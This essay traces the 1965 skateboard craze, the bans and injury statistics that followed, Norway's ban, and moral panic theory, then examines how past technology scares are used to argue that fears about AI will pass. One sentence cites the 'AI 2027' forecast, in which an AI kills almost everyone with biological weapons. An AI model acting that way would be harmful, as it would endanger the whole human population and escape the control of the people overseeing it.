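# The 1965 skateboard bans and the use of past technology scares in arguments about AI

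## What happened to skateboards in 1965?

The skateboard was a homemade toy, best known in California, that became an American craze in 1964 and 1965. Doctors warned against it, several cities banned it from their streets or sidewalks, and by the winter of 1965 hardly anyone was buying one. People who expect the alarm about artificial intelligence to pass point to older alarms that did, including this one. Pessimists Archive's *Skateboarding* is one entry in a collection of such alarms.

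In those arguments, a moral panic is a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the harm that a group or practice does. A technology panic is a moral panic about a new device or medium. A false alarm is a warning of harm that never came or was much smaller than predicted. A base rate is how often something happens across a class of cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares the new one.

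What happened to skateboards in 1965 is less well documented than the retellings make it seem.

### From crate scooters to a national craze

Children had been building something close to a skateboard for decades, popping the rivets that held a roller skate together and screwing the halves to a board. The Strong, a museum of play in Rochester, New York, traces the skateboard to the crate scooter of the 1940s and 1950s, a length of two-by-four with roller-skate wheels underneath and a wooden box and handlebars on top. Some children took off the box and rode the plank. Craig Snyder, who wrote a 912-page book on the sport, disputes the usual account that bored California surfers invented skateboarding on a day without waves. He cites a recollection of skateboarders in Washington, D.C., in the early 1950s, and a Florida man who built his first board at eight, years before he took up surfing.

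Skateboards met opposition as early as 1959. That spring, some seniors at Pasadena High School saw surfing films in which riders rolled down the cement ramps at La Jolla, and in less than a week they had made their own boards. Womxn Skate History's *Leigh Zaremba* (2023) recounts two articles from the *Pasadena Independent*, a cheerful one of 29 May about boys and girls riding on concrete and one of 3 June about a 21-year-old man who had broken his leg on a skateboard a month before his wedding. That same year, the *Los Angeles Times* reported an effort to ban skateboards in Pasadena, citing an increase in accidents and injuries. Pessimists Archive mentions the effort but not its outcome, so it can be counted only as an attempted ban.

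Factory production also began in 1959, when a California firm, Roller Derby, started selling boards through skating rinks. Business was slow until August 1963, when Larry Stevenson, the publisher of a surfing magazine, decided to manufacture a better board under the name Makaha. Sports Illustrated's *The skateboard may prove as big and giddy a fad*, from May 1964, reports that Makaha sold 57 boards in its first month and expected to make 4,000 that May. The boards cost $12.95 each by post, and Macy's in New York and department stores in St. Louis and Miami also stocked them. One competitor started on 26 March with, in his words, "nothing but the idea and a little dough" and within five days had delivered 1,200 boards to a drugstore chain.

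The craze spread partly through shops and television and partly through families who moved house. In Montoursville, Pennsylvania, it may have begun with a 16-year-old who brought his board when his family moved from Redwood City, according to a September 1964 newspaper story reprinted in Webb Weekly's *Grit* (2025). The dated clippings in Womxn Skate History's *1960s News Clippings* (2023) come from newspapers in sixteen states, and nearly all were published between April 1964 and July 1965. More than 300 people and twenty teams competed in Anaheim on a weekend in May 1965, according to TEGNA's *First International Skateboard Championships 1965 Anaheim, California*, and ABC broadcast the championships nationally.

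### The doctors' bulletin and the LIFE article

On 21 April 1965, a month before Anaheim, a San Diego television station ran a film report, shot in La Jolla, on the skateboard craze. Kurator (2022), an online film library, has both the footage and the script. According to the reporter, Mel Knoepp, the California Medical Association had recently issued a special bulletin titled "Skateboards a new medical menace."

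Knoepp gave only the bulletin's title. His script contains no injury count from the bulletin, no advice to parents and no call for a ban, and the usual histories of the craze do not quote the document either. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that California's state medical association called skateboards a medical menace in or shortly before April 1965. It does not support the claim that the American Medical Association, the national body, did so. Knoepp's tone was not especially fearful. He talked of skinned shins "from coast to coast", mentioned that neighbours had complained about the noise, and closed with a joke about scholarship winners needing a college with smooth sidewalks.

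LIFE, then one of the country's most widely read magazines, was harsher. Its article introduced the skateboard as "the new fad and menace", said it was as dangerous as the hot rod, and called it a menace "to limb and even to life". It reported that two children in different parts of the country had died the previous month when they careened into traffic on their boards. *Too much moxie breeds mayhem in the streets* (2012), a discussion thread about the photographs, dates the article to 14 May 1965. LIFE also publicized the craze. It illustrated the article with Bill Eppridge's pictures of New Yorkers riding, and it put Patti McGee, the national girls' champion, on a cover that year.

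### Which cities, and what did they ban?

By the time the article appeared, some cities had already acted. Knoepp said in April that city authorities, which he did not name, had banned skateboards from downtown sidewalks as a menace to pedestrians. A reader in the thread about the LIFE photographs posted a sentence, apparently from the article, saying that several cities in Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and California had banned the boards on all public thoroughfares. That was much stricter than a downtown sidewalk ban, because children could no longer ride on the street outside their homes and had little left except driveways and playgrounds.

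The Strong museum also reports that some officials urged shops not to sell skateboards and parents not to buy them. Like most accounts, it says that "many cities" had banned skateboarding by the end of 1965. None of these accounts lists the ordinances or gives a total that anyone could check.

Most reports of bans that name a city concern other years. Sarah Pileggi's September 1975 article for *Sports Illustrated*, reproduced in Skate and Annoy's *Sports Illustrated on Skateboarding*, says San Diego and several smaller cities banned skateboards from streets and sidewalks, but it describes the sport's second boom. The Encyclopedia of Milwaukee says that city banned the boards from most public places but gives no date. Palm Beach, Florida, was enforcing a 31-year-old ordinance against skateboarders in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cities Fed Up, 'Making Criminals' Out of Skateboarders*.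 If that age is right, the rule dates from about 1956, before any factory was making skateboards, and may have started as a rule about something else. For 1965, one can say with confidence only that cities in at least four states had bans by the middle of May, and it remains unknown how many cities had them or which ones.

The best-documented skateboard ban of 1965 was in Ottawa, Canada. Womxn Skate History's *Canadian Skurfing* (2024) traces it through the city's newspapers from April to August. The police did not want a ban at first. In April one constable proposed setting aside certain driveways for riders and building paved courses in city parks, and another wondered whether Ottawa might host an international contest. By 21 May the second constable was citing injuries, comparing a skateboard to a guided missile and saying he would prefer an outright ban. A traffic committee resolved to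 bar skateboards from public property for safety reasons. About a hundred teenagers protested at the newspaper's offices, but the ban was in place by early August.

In Pembroke, a smaller town in the same province, the mayor instead closed a street to cars and put a barrier of hay and netting at the bottom of the hill. Some Americans also set aside places to skate. Purpose-built skateparks opened in Albany, Oregon, on 1 July 1965 and in Tucson, Arizona, on 3 September, according to Concrete Disciples' *Skateboard History* (The Strong dates Tucson's opening to May). If the problem was children rolling into traffic, closing a street addressed it at least as directly as a ban did.

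### Why sales collapsed

Brooke (2023), in *The History Of Skateboarding (Explained)*, dates skateboarding's crash to the autumn of 1965, when cancelled Christmas orders cost manufacturers huge sums. The sport's first magazine, *The Quarterly Skateboarder*, stopped publishing late that year after four issues.

Nobody knows how high skateboard sales had been, so it is hard to say how far they fell. The commonly cited figure is 50 million boards, but accounts give it incompatible meanings. The Strong gives it as an estimate of the boards manufacturers made between 1963 and 1965. Howard (2025), in *Super Surfer*, gives it as US sales in those years, Encyclopedia of Surfing's *We Own the Sidewalks* as reported worldwide sales over the first half of the decade, and Pileggi as sales in 1965 alone. The number looks like an estimate from inside the trade, which in April 1965 was predicting sales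 of 30 million by the end of the summer. Making 50 million boards in a year would have taken about a thousand firms, each producing at Makaha's May 1964 rate. Production certainly grew after that month, but the figure is better taken to mean only that the number of boards was very large.

The crash is usually blamed on bans and bad publicity. The Skateboarding Heritage Foundation's *The Quarterly Skateboarder, 1964-1965* lists both among the reasons for the decline, and Howard, a doctoral candidate in history at Baylor University, argues that alarmist responses attached a stigma to skateboards. This explanation is probably partly right. A parent who had read LIFE could prevent a purchase more easily than police could stop children from riding, and a shopkeeper who gave in to city officials could prevent many purchases.

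The dates don't fit this explanation well, though. Cities in four states had bans by mid-May, a week before the crowd in Anaheim, and the crash came months later. Bans may have multiplied over the summer, but that is a guess without dated ordinances. Even the evidence from Ottawa is inconclusive. Shops there had sold out of boards in April, but by 6 August, as the ban came in, the boards in one display had been marked down from $5.99 to $2.19. The ban may have ended demand, or it may have come just as teenagers were losing interest.

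Brooke gives more weight to flaws in the product. Early boards had steel wheels from roller skates. The clay composition wheels that replaced them rode more smoothly and were the cheapest to make, but they did not grip the road, and riders had some nasty falls. A shop owner told Pileggi that hitting "so much as a cigarette butt" would send the child and the board in different directions. Brooke says the manufacturers were too busy making boards to improve them. Pileggi's own explanation is that children had pushed a good toy to its limits and then wanted something new. The two explanations are nearly the same, since the wheels largely set those limits.

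Overproduction explains the size of the manufacturers' losses better than it explains why children stopped buying skateboards. But a child needs only one, and if sales were anywhere near what the industry said, most children who wanted a skateboard must have had one by that autumn.

Most of the supposed causes of the 1965 crash came back in the 1970s, which allows a rough check on them. By 1975 Los Angeles doctors were again treating large numbers of skateboard fractures, San Diego had a ban, and the city of Los Angeles had laid speed bumps across a storm drain popular with riders. The sport kept growing anyway, and by 1977, according to Pessimists Archive, it was a billion-dollar business. The main difference was the wheel, now made of polyurethane, a tough plastic soft enough to grip the pavement in a turn and roll over a small stone. It let riders do things that clay wheels had not, such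 as riding up the walls of empty swimming pools. One comparison across ten years proves little, and Brooke blames safety worries and the price of insurance for closing many skateparks before a second crash around 1980. But the comparison suggests that bans and frightening headlines were not enough, on their own, to end a sport in which children were still finding new things to try. Most likely, the skateboard of 1965 was a limited toy that had saturated its market, and the warnings and bans hastened the crash by an amount that nobody can now measure.

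The new wheel came from Frank Nasworthy, a suspended engineering student. Around 1970 he came across urethane roller-skate wheels at a small plastics company in Virginia, where they had done poorly because rink skaters found them slow. By 1973 he was in California selling a skateboard version called Cadillac Wheels. Skateboarding made its Olympic debut at the Tokyo 2020 Games.

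## Was the alarm about skateboards a moral panic?

Whether the doctors and city councils of 1965 overreacted to skateboards depends on how many riders got hurt, how badly, and how other people viewed the injuries. Skateboarding's later success, including its place in the Olympics, does not settle the question, since boxing is also an Olympic sport and few people think it is harmless.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen established "moral panic" as a technical term in 1972, in a book about the British reaction to Mods and Rockers, two youth groups blamed for disturbances at seaside resorts. In Cohen's account, a group comes to look like a threat to society's values, the press stereotypes it, editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, experts offer remedies, and then the trouble fades or goes underground. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist, which Garland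 (2008) summarises in *On the concept of moral panic*. The five criteria are concern about some conduct; hostility towards the people responsible, who become "folk devils"; consensus, meaning a broad and unified reaction; disproportion, meaning that people exaggerate the conduct or the threat; and volatility, meaning that the alarm starts suddenly and can end just as suddenly.

According to Garland, people in a true moral panic treat the conduct as a symptom of a wider moral decline. He thinks the list leaves out this feature, which mattered to Cohen.

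### Concern, hostility, consensus and volatility

The California doctors' bulletin, the LIFE article and the city bans all show concern about skateboards in 1965, and that concern extended beyond the coasts. *Head Injuries in Skateboarding*, a student page on UBC Wiki, lists in its references a 1965 article from the Wisconsin State Board of Health's bulletin, "The high price of skateboarding".

Hostility is harder to show. The best evidence comes from *Popular Mechanics*, a magazine for home tinkerers, which ran five pages on skateboard stunts in July 1965. Skate and Annoy's *Skateboarding in popular mechanics 1965* reprints the text. The article quotes an unnamed "prominent psychologist" who calls the skateboard "a symbol of defiance" with which the young show scorn for what their elders taught them about life and limb. This is the kind of claim Garland has in mind, since the psychologist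 was more worried about disrespect than about injuries. But the writers, John Boykin and Bob Grant, seem to have quoted the remark mainly to make fun of it. They joked that if it was true, all of American youth was in revolt, since children were now going almost straight from the teething ring to the skateboard. They then cheerfully described high jumps, handstands and a motorised board.

One anonymous expert, quoted as a joke, is weak evidence that Americans saw skateboarders as villains. Much of the harsh language of 1965 was about the board, not the rider. LIFE called the skateboard a menace, and the Ottawa constable compared it to a guided missile. Many riders were children whose parents had bought them their boards. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and by that standard the 1965 alarm is a marginal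 case.

Not everyone agreed that skateboards were a threat. ABC televised the Anaheim championships in the same month that LIFE published its warning, and *Skaterdater*, a short film about skateboarding, received an Academy Award nomination, according to The Strong. In 1966 the director Claude Jutra made *The Devil's Toy*, a tongue-in-cheek short, in Montreal. Reason's *Friday A/V Club* describes it as mocking the panics that greet children on skateboards. A Canadian film from 1966 is not evidence of what Americans thought in May 1965, and its satire implies that some people were alarmed. But it does show that people were already mocking the alarm by 1966.

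The alarm was volatile. It peaked in the spring and summer of 1965 and faded when the craze did. Volatility is the least informative of the five criteria here, though, because people had an obvious reason to stop worrying about skateboards once hardly anyone was riding them. The worry returned when skateboards became popular again in the 1970s.

### How dangerous was a skateboard?

That leaves disproportion, and some sociologists doubt that anyone can measure it, since fear and harm have no common unit. Goode, who defends the concept using the 1960s alarm about LSD, replies that the same critics compare fear with danger when they call the fear of LSD a reasonable response to a real danger. Under Goode's own test, an activity that does real harm can still be the object of a panic if it attracts more fear and more control than other activities that are at least as harmful. Applying the test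 to skateboards means asking whether they were more dangerous than things children did without anyone calling for a ban.

Good national figures for 1965 do not seem to exist. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency whose hospital sample supplies the later numbers, was created only in 1972. The Strong attributes the bans to the large number of injuries in emergency rooms but gives no total. The two deaths in a month that LIFE reported are terrible, but they do not establish a death rate.

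The injury data closest in time to the 1965 bans are in S. H. Schuman's "Skateboard Injuries in a Campus Community", published in *Clinical Pediatrics* in 1967. Feletti and Brymer (2018), in *Pediatric and Adolescent Injury in Skateboarding*, list it among the few studies that reported injuries relative to the number of participants, which is the measure needed to judge the alarm. But it covers only one campus community, so any injury rate from it can't safely be applied to San Diego or New York.

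The earliest available national rate is for 1998. *Skateboard-associated injuries* (Kyle, Nance and colleagues, 2002) calculates a participation-based injury rate by dividing estimates of injuries treated in emergency departments by survey estimates of the number of participants aged seven or over. The rate per 1,000 participants was 8.9 for skateboarding, 3.9 for in-line skating and 21.2 for basketball. Allowing for sampling error, the skateboarding rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6.2 to 11.6 and the basketball rate from 18.3 to 24.1, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between those two sports. *Skateboarding: A Surprisingly Safe Sport* (Kuwana, 2002) gives more rates from the same research, including 20.7 for football and 11.5 for bicycling. The bicycling rate falls within skateboarding's range, so the data don't clearly show which of those two had the higher rate.

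Only 2.9% of the skateboard injuries needed hospital admission. Multiplied by the injury rate, that is roughly one admission a year for every 4,000 riders. Kyle and colleagues concluded that skateboarding is a comparatively safe sport, and nobody was trying to ban basketball, so the alarm looks disproportionate on Goode's test.

Skateboarding injuries look very different when reported as a count. *Epidemiology of skateboarding-related injuries sustained by children and adolescents* (McKenzie, Fletcher and colleagues, 2016) estimated that American emergency departments treated 1,226,868 people aged 5 to 19 for these injuries from 1990 to 2008. The researchers took 29,921 actual cases from a network of about 100 hospitals and weighted each one to represent hospitals outside the sample. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New Study Finds Skateboarding Sent About 176 Youth to U.S. EDs* (2016) gave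 the total as a daily figure in its headline.

Both numbers are arithmetically correct, but 1.2 million is the total for nineteen years, an average of 64,572 injuries a year. The total also doesn't account for how many children were riding. If twice as many children ride, injuries will double even if each child's risk stays the same. A sprained ankle and a fractured skull also each count as one injury, and 96.9% of these patients did not need to be admitted to hospital.

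The injury rate per rider is uncertain because estimates of the number of riders vary widely. McKenzie and colleagues mention estimates ranging from 5.8 million under-18s to 74 million people over seven. The lower estimate gives about 11 injuries per 1,000 riders a year, which is not far from the 1998 rate. The higher one, which may be a misprint, gives fewer than one. McKenzie and colleagues divided injuries by the number of all children in the age group, including those who didn't skateboard, and found that this rate rose by 379% between 1994 and 2008. That figure doesn't separate an increase in skateboarding from an increase in how dangerous it was.

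Riding probably did get more dangerous for a while. Kyle and colleagues estimated that the injury rate per participant doubled between 1993, when it was 4.5, and 1998. This increase made the headlines. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Skateboard-Related Injuries Double in Recent Years* (2002) mentions the sport's relative safety only well down the page, and HealthDay's *Skateboarding Riskier Than Ever* covered the same research, whose data went back only to 1987.

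Injury counts are useful to hospitals, which have to treat every broken wrist whatever the injury rate. Quinn, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The Epidemiology of Skateboarding Injuries*, found 5,026 skateboarding injuries at public hospitals on Australia's Gold Coast in ten years, 44% of them fractures, and described a heavy burden on orthopaedic and emergency staff. Rethnam, Yesupalan and Sinha (2008), in *Skateboards*, found 50 patients in five years at the orthopaedic unit of one British hospital and concluded that calls for a ban were unjustified. Neither group knew how many people in its area were skateboarding, so they could not calculate how risky it was.

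### How far do the later figures apply to 1965?

The 1998 rate is seriously limited as evidence about 1965 because both the boards and the riders had changed. Clay wheels were long gone by 1998. Rutherford, Friedman and colleagues (1978), in *Hazard analysis injuries associated with skateboards*, found that a third of the injured had been skating for less than a week, and a great many riders in the spring of 1965 must have been in their first week. However, riders in the 1990s were copying stunts from television that nobody had tried on a clay-wheeled board. Skateboarding was probably more dangerous per rider in 1965 than in 1998, but how much more is unknown.

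The other limit is that the comparison counts participants rather than hours. Someone who rode a few times in a year counts the same as someone who rode every afternoon. If the average basketball player spent about 2.4 times as many hours playing as the average skateboarder spent riding, the two sports would be equally dangerous per hour. If the gap were larger, basketball would be safer. Feletti and Brymer found only one study that measured injuries against exposure. A later survey of skateboarders, reported in LER Magazine's *Skateboarding Survey*, found 0.55 injuries per 1,000 hours of practice. At that rate, someone who skated five hours a week would get hurt about once in seven years. The survey relied on riders' own reports, though, and Hunter (2012), in *Epidemiology of injury in skateboarding*, warns that such studies are hard to compare because their populations and definitions of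 injury differ.

The evidence is more consistent about what kills skateboarders. In Kyle and colleagues' data, injuries that led to hospital admission were 11.4 times as likely as other injuries to have come from a crash with a motor vehicle. McKenzie and colleagues excluded five deaths from their analysis, all of skateboarders struck by vehicles. The two children in LIFE had also rolled into traffic. The magazine may have exaggerated, but it was right that traffic was the danger.

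The alarm was more clearly exaggerated during the next boom, in the mid-1970s. Norwegian newspapers cited American statistics of 75,000 injured children, along with a forecast, attributed to US health authorities, of 375,000 injuries, 50,000 hospitalisations and 50 deaths a year. The forecast implies that 13% of the injured would be hospitalised, more than four times the share in Kyle and colleagues' study. Its injury total is also far above the figure of just over 100,000 emergency visits that Children's Hospital of Philadelphia gave for 2001, after years of rapid growth. The forecast comes to us second-hand, and hospitals in the 1970s may have admitted patients more readily, but it still looks far too high.

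### Norway's ban

Those figures helped to produce a ban in Norway that made it illegal to own, use or sell a skateboard for more than a decade. *Pavement policies* (Langseth and Bergsgard, 2025) calls it the only comprehensive national ban. The paper's summary dates the ban from 1977 to 1989, but its text gives a provisional ban on 15 March 1978 and a permanent one on 7 September 1978. Rethnam and colleagues place it in the 1980s. The 1978 dates are the most specific and match the regulation. The law behind the regulation took effect in September 1977, which may explain the earlier year.

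Norwegian officials said they were preventing accidents. Skateboarders described a moral panic, saying the state was frightened of a new and irreverent culture. Langseth and Bergsgard think neither explanation is enough. Safety alone doesn't explain why Norway let people climb rocks and paddle white water without a certificate, and the country had few skateboarders to be frightened of.

Norway had a new law, the Product Control Act, which legislators had first conceived as a measure against chemical pollution. In December 1976 the roads directorate asked whether it could be used on skateboards. Enforcing the Act fell to the pollution authority, whose staff had technical and scientific training but little experience of consumer goods. The authority suggested milder measures, but these needed the help of the police or the road authorities, who were reluctant, and a large majority on the Product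 Control Council wanted a total ban. Skateboards became the first case under the Act. The authority's director later said that a total ban was the easiest way to deal with them. When a newspaper journalist rang the police in 1984 to ask why skateboarding was illegal, the police suggested asking the roads directorate, which suggested the pollution authority.

Officials also classed the skateboard as a toy, which mattered because people expect some injuries in a sport, but a toy that breaks children's arms looks like a faulty product. By the time the ban ended in 1989, the pollution authority was promoting skateboarding as a challenging sport. This change supports Langseth and Bergsgard's argument but doesn't prove it, because Norwegian politics had also turned against regulation during the 1980s. Their sources are also limited to official papers, a documentary, a podcast and a dozen newspaper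 articles.

Norway's case shows that a ban is not proof of a panic, because a committee can produce a very severe ban even if none of its members is especially frightened. Some American councils in 1965 may have used traffic ordinances simply because those were the laws they had available, but this is a guess until someone checks their records.

### Hazard, exaggeration and remedy

Calling the 1965 alarm a moral panic conflates three questions: whether skateboards were hurting children, whether people exaggerated the harm, and whether a ban was the right remedy.

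Skateboards were hurting children. Some broke bones and a few died, and a doctor who said so in 1965 was not imagining things.

It is less certain whether people exaggerated the danger. Words like "menace" were probably too strong for a toy that injured a smaller share of its users than basketball did in later years, when the data were better. But we don't have the injury rate for 1965, and there are decent reasons to think it was higher. Since the evidence of hostility is also weak and there was no consensus, the 1965 alarm was at most a mild and partial moral panic.

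Some bans were more justified than others. Keeping children out of traffic addressed the deadliest risk, and would have been sensible even if every headline that spring had been exaggerated. Pressuring shops not to sell skateboards is much harder to defend. Skateparks were an imperfect alternative. Feletti and Brymer cite evidence that skateparks keep riders away from cars and lower the odds of severe brain injury, but also that they encourage harder tricks and can produce worse fractures. Helmets reduced the odds of brain injury even more, by over half in one set of trauma records.

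## How did old scares become an argument about AI?

The argument that alarm about AI will pass rests on many old alarms and the pattern people see in them. The skateboard scare is one of these, but the argument can be made without it.

### Pessimists Archive

Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist, founded and curates Pessimists Archive. Anslow reprints old newspaper clippings with the paper, page and date so readers can look them up. A typical clipping, from page 9 of the *Bismarck Tribune* of 20 January 1987, reports students fleeing computing as the "fad fades". Anslow also writes longer articles, including histories of the "forgotten war" on the beeper and on the Walkman, and co-wrote a March 2023 piece on a century of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs.

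Clippings are persuasive because the reader, unlike the journalist, knows what happened next. But a clipping shows only that somebody printed a worry, not how many people shared it. Without the jokes around it, the psychologist's remark in *Popular Mechanics* would look like good evidence of a moral panic.

Pessimists Archive says it aims to educate people about technophobia and moral panics, on the theory that looking back at old fears is the best "antidote to fear of the new". Organisations support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". The archive is therefore not a neutral sample, though that doesn't make any clipping false. Its newsletter explains the fears with a joke by the novelist Douglas Adams that anything invented after you turn thirty-five is "against the natural order of things". If that is right, people's alarm about an invention has more to do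 with their age than with the invention itself.

The journalist Jason Feifer made a podcast on the same theme, also called Pessimists Archive. In *What Will We Fear Next*, an episode from the COVID-19 pandemic, he describes fear as moving in cycles, from novels to radio to video games, and says history shows that each fear has an endpoint. But one guest, the *New York Times* technology columnist Kevin Roose, says it "serves a purpose" to question new technologies and ask what could go wrong with them.

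### What the skateboard article concludes

The Pessimists Archive article on skateboards is surprisingly mild. It acknowledges that riders ran a "real risk of injury" and says that this risk and the noise made the sport an easy target for bans. It doesn't mention the California doctors' bulletin of 1965. Its danger figures come from 1977, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission reported 28 deaths and 100,000 injuries related to skateboarding. Although those numbers are well below the forecast that Norwegian newspapers printed, they represent real harm.

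Much of the rest is about Norway, where some riders smuggled boards in and built ramps in isolated forests. In the mid-1980s they petitioned for clubs with their own ramps. The government agreed, which was the first step toward ending the ban.

The article concludes that whether people call something a "real" sport or "real" art depends largely on social approval. Photography went a long time without that approval, and people once mocked roller skating too. Pessimists Archive's *Skating is Finally a ‘Real’ Sport* makes the same point about the Tokyo Olympics, and adds that posters against skateboarding appeared around the city even then.

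This claim is about skateboarding's status rather than its danger, and a sport can win acceptance without becoming safer. The longer article also doesn't mention AI, so anyone who uses skateboards to argue against warnings about AI has to make that connection themselves.

### From the archive to AI

The people who did take the step cited the collection as a whole. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in his 2023 essay "AI Will Save the World" that the site's history of technology-driven moral panics makes the pattern "vividly clear", and that the present panic is not even the first about AI. Pessimists Archive reprints the passage among its endorsements. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, praised the site for documenting alarm over electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio, and wondered whether statements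 about human extinction would appear there once the current alarm had died down. Ng was partly joking, but he assumed that the alarm would die down, which is the point in dispute.

People can admire the archive without arguing this way. The psychologist Steven Pinker has called it "invaluable" for putting today's technology panics in perspective. But his *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins its case against AI doom with one forecast, *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Someone can object to the events in that forecast without knowing about past scares over bicycles or radio.

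People were still citing past alarms in arguments about AI in 2026. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares talk of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade with failed predictions about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next one to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably towards a nuclear war. These cases are much closer to the AI warnings than the skateboard scare is, since serious people were predicting a catastrophe for everybody. They are also less comforting, because tens of millions of people died in the next war even though European civilisation survived it.

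*AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) also describes a long line of apocalyptic warnings about technology. According to Pitcher, people in the AI industry bring up the end of the world whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention brings investment. Promotion for Anslow's interviews gives nearly the opposite explanation. The blurb for Rational Optimist Podcast's *Why The Ruling Class Fears AI (And It's a Good Thing)* attributes the panic to elites who feel threatened by new technology, and Rational Optimist Podcast's *Why the AI Panic is a Lie (And It's a Good Thing)* advertises Anslow's view that the panic is about power and not safety. Both explanations could be true of different people. But if sceptics can trace the same alarm to the people selling AI and to the people threatened by it, finding a motive is fairly easy and does little to show that the alarm is false.

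Anslow doesn't dismiss every fear about AI. In *New Podcast*, McBride announced an interview with him about "the only AI fear worth serious consideration", though the announcement doesn't name the fear. Some of Anslow's articles are also more careful than the podcast titles. In one listed on his Freethink page, he uses an American attempt to ban fake photographs in 1912 to ask how best to regulate images altered by AI, rather than whether to worry about them. In a July 2024 opinion piece in The Daily Beast, he says the electoral chaos that experts had expected from deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) had so far been an anti-climax. Comparing a specific prediction about AI with what happened is better evidence than comparing AI with the Walkman, although the headline sensibly ends with "Yet", since the chaos could still come.

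### The tech panic cycle

Some writers have turned the pattern into a theory with advice attached. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" with four stages:

- **Trusting Beginnings:** Few people outside the field know about the technology, and fear is low until critics begin to raise the alarm.
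- **Rising Panic:** Journalists, politicians and threatened industries spread the alarm until it reaches a "height of hysteria".
- **Deflating Fears:** The public starts using the technology and finds it useful, and the critics lose their audience.
- **Moving On:** The technology is ordinary, people laugh at the old fears, and the critics find something newer to worry about.

In May 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, in the Rising Panic stage. They asked lawmakers to "hit pause" on new rules aimed directly at the technology until it reached the last stage. They wanted any necessary laws to address actual harms.

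Grady and Castro draw their evidence from past scares about printed books, recorded sound and films. Newspapers blamed sentimental novels for a girl's suicide and jazz for murder, and in 1927 a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro also have a good reply to people who think that AI is the first technology to frighten anyone this much. Newspapers accused bicycles of driving people insane, although Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, once said that nobody got upset when bicycles showed up.

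The trouble is that a lawmaker who waited for the last stage, Moving On, could wait for decades. On Grady and Castro's own account, printing stayed in its trusting stage from the fifteenth century until about 1817, and critics were still attacking novels in the 1880s. Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, but recorded sound reached the last stage only after a musicians' strike against recording that began in 1942. New products spread much faster now, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The cycle may have sped up as well, but three historical cases aren't enough to estimate by how much.

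The musicians' dispute also ended in a bargain. After a Senate committee hearing, the union agreed to wind down its recording ban in return for royalties. Fear may have subsided partly because the union had won those royalties, and not only because the public had come to like records. Grady and Castro partly concede this, saying that many past concerns were legitimate and that when a feared harm didn't arrive, it was often because society and markets had adapted.

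### Orben's Sisyphean cycle

The main scholarly account of why these scares recur leads to almost the opposite advice. It began when Amy Orben, a psychologist finishing a doctorate on social media and teenagers, was embarrassed to find a 1941 paper by Mary Preston, an American paediatrician. Preston had studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben told Feifer that it felt like exactly the conversation she had been having for three years, "just 80 years before".

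Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, names the pattern after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever. In the first stage, panic creation, a new technology takes up more of children's time, and adults connect it with something that already worries them, such as delinquency or depression. They tend to assume that technology shapes society and that society can do little to shape technology.

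The next stage is political outsourcing. Politicians gain attention by standing up for children, and blaming comic books is easier than dealing with poverty or poor schools. They then ask scientists for the answer, and research money follows.

The scientists start over with each new technology because they have no shared theory that applies to radio, television and phones alike. They first ask the crudest question, whether the technology harms children in general, and only later ask which children, which content and in which direction the effect runs. By then a newer device has usually arrived. In the last stage, the research comes too late to guide policy, the public moves on to the newer device, and the process starts again.

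The skateboard fits this last stage well, although it was a toy and not a medium. Even the campus injury study came out only after the craze had collapsed, so the councils of 1965 had to decide without it.

Orben clearly doubts some of the fears. She criticises the evidence behind the alarms about comic books and television violence, and in 2019 she and a co-author reanalysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents. According to the *Scientific American* report that Feifer quotes, they found that technology use was linked to wellbeing about as weakly as eating potatoes was. That is an average, though, so a parent can't use it to work out how technology is affecting one child.

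But in the 2020 paper, Orben criticizes research for answering the fears too slowly; she doesn't claim that the fears are always wrong. In her account, evidence never settles the old worries. People lose interest because a new technology distracts them, so a fear's fading doesn't prove it was mistaken. She also expects someone to invent a seriously harmful technology sooner or later, and wants society to be able to spot and curtail it quickly.

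That is why Orben can't recommend waiting. She draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, it is so entrenched that controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. Grady and Castro would have lawmakers wait until the panic is over, but by Orben's reasoning it may then be too late to do much. Orben also rejects the most cautious response, making inventors prove that a product is harmless, because it could block useful inventions. Instead she suggests that experts recommend policies before the evidence is complete, and that others monitor the results and correct mistakes.

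Orben's cases are nearly all about children and their leisure, so her paper has little direct bearing on human extinction. She has since extended her complaint to AI. According to the University of Cambridge, she and another researcher warn in a report in *Science* that research on the harms of digital technology, including AI, is stuck in a "failing cycle" too slow to hold companies to account.

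### Three arguments from the same history

People draw three quite different arguments from all this, often without saying which one they mean.

The boldest version of the argument is a prediction that the fear of AI will prove wrong because past fears of new technology did. Ng's joke comes close to this, as does Grady and Castro's slogan "This Time Is Not Different". People in every generation have thought their own case exceptional, and they were as sincere and articulate as anyone warning about AI today. Someone who has heard many such warnings, all of them false, has some reason to doubt a new one.

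A more modest argument treats the old scares as a base rate. If fears of new technology are usually exaggerated, a sensible person starts with a low estimate of the chance that any new fear is justified, and raises it only when specific evidence comes in. If one past alarm in ten had been justified (the number is invented), the starting estimate for the next would be one in ten. On this argument, AI could still be the exception, but the people who think so would have to provide the evidence. Most of what Grady and Castro write fits this version better than their slogan does.

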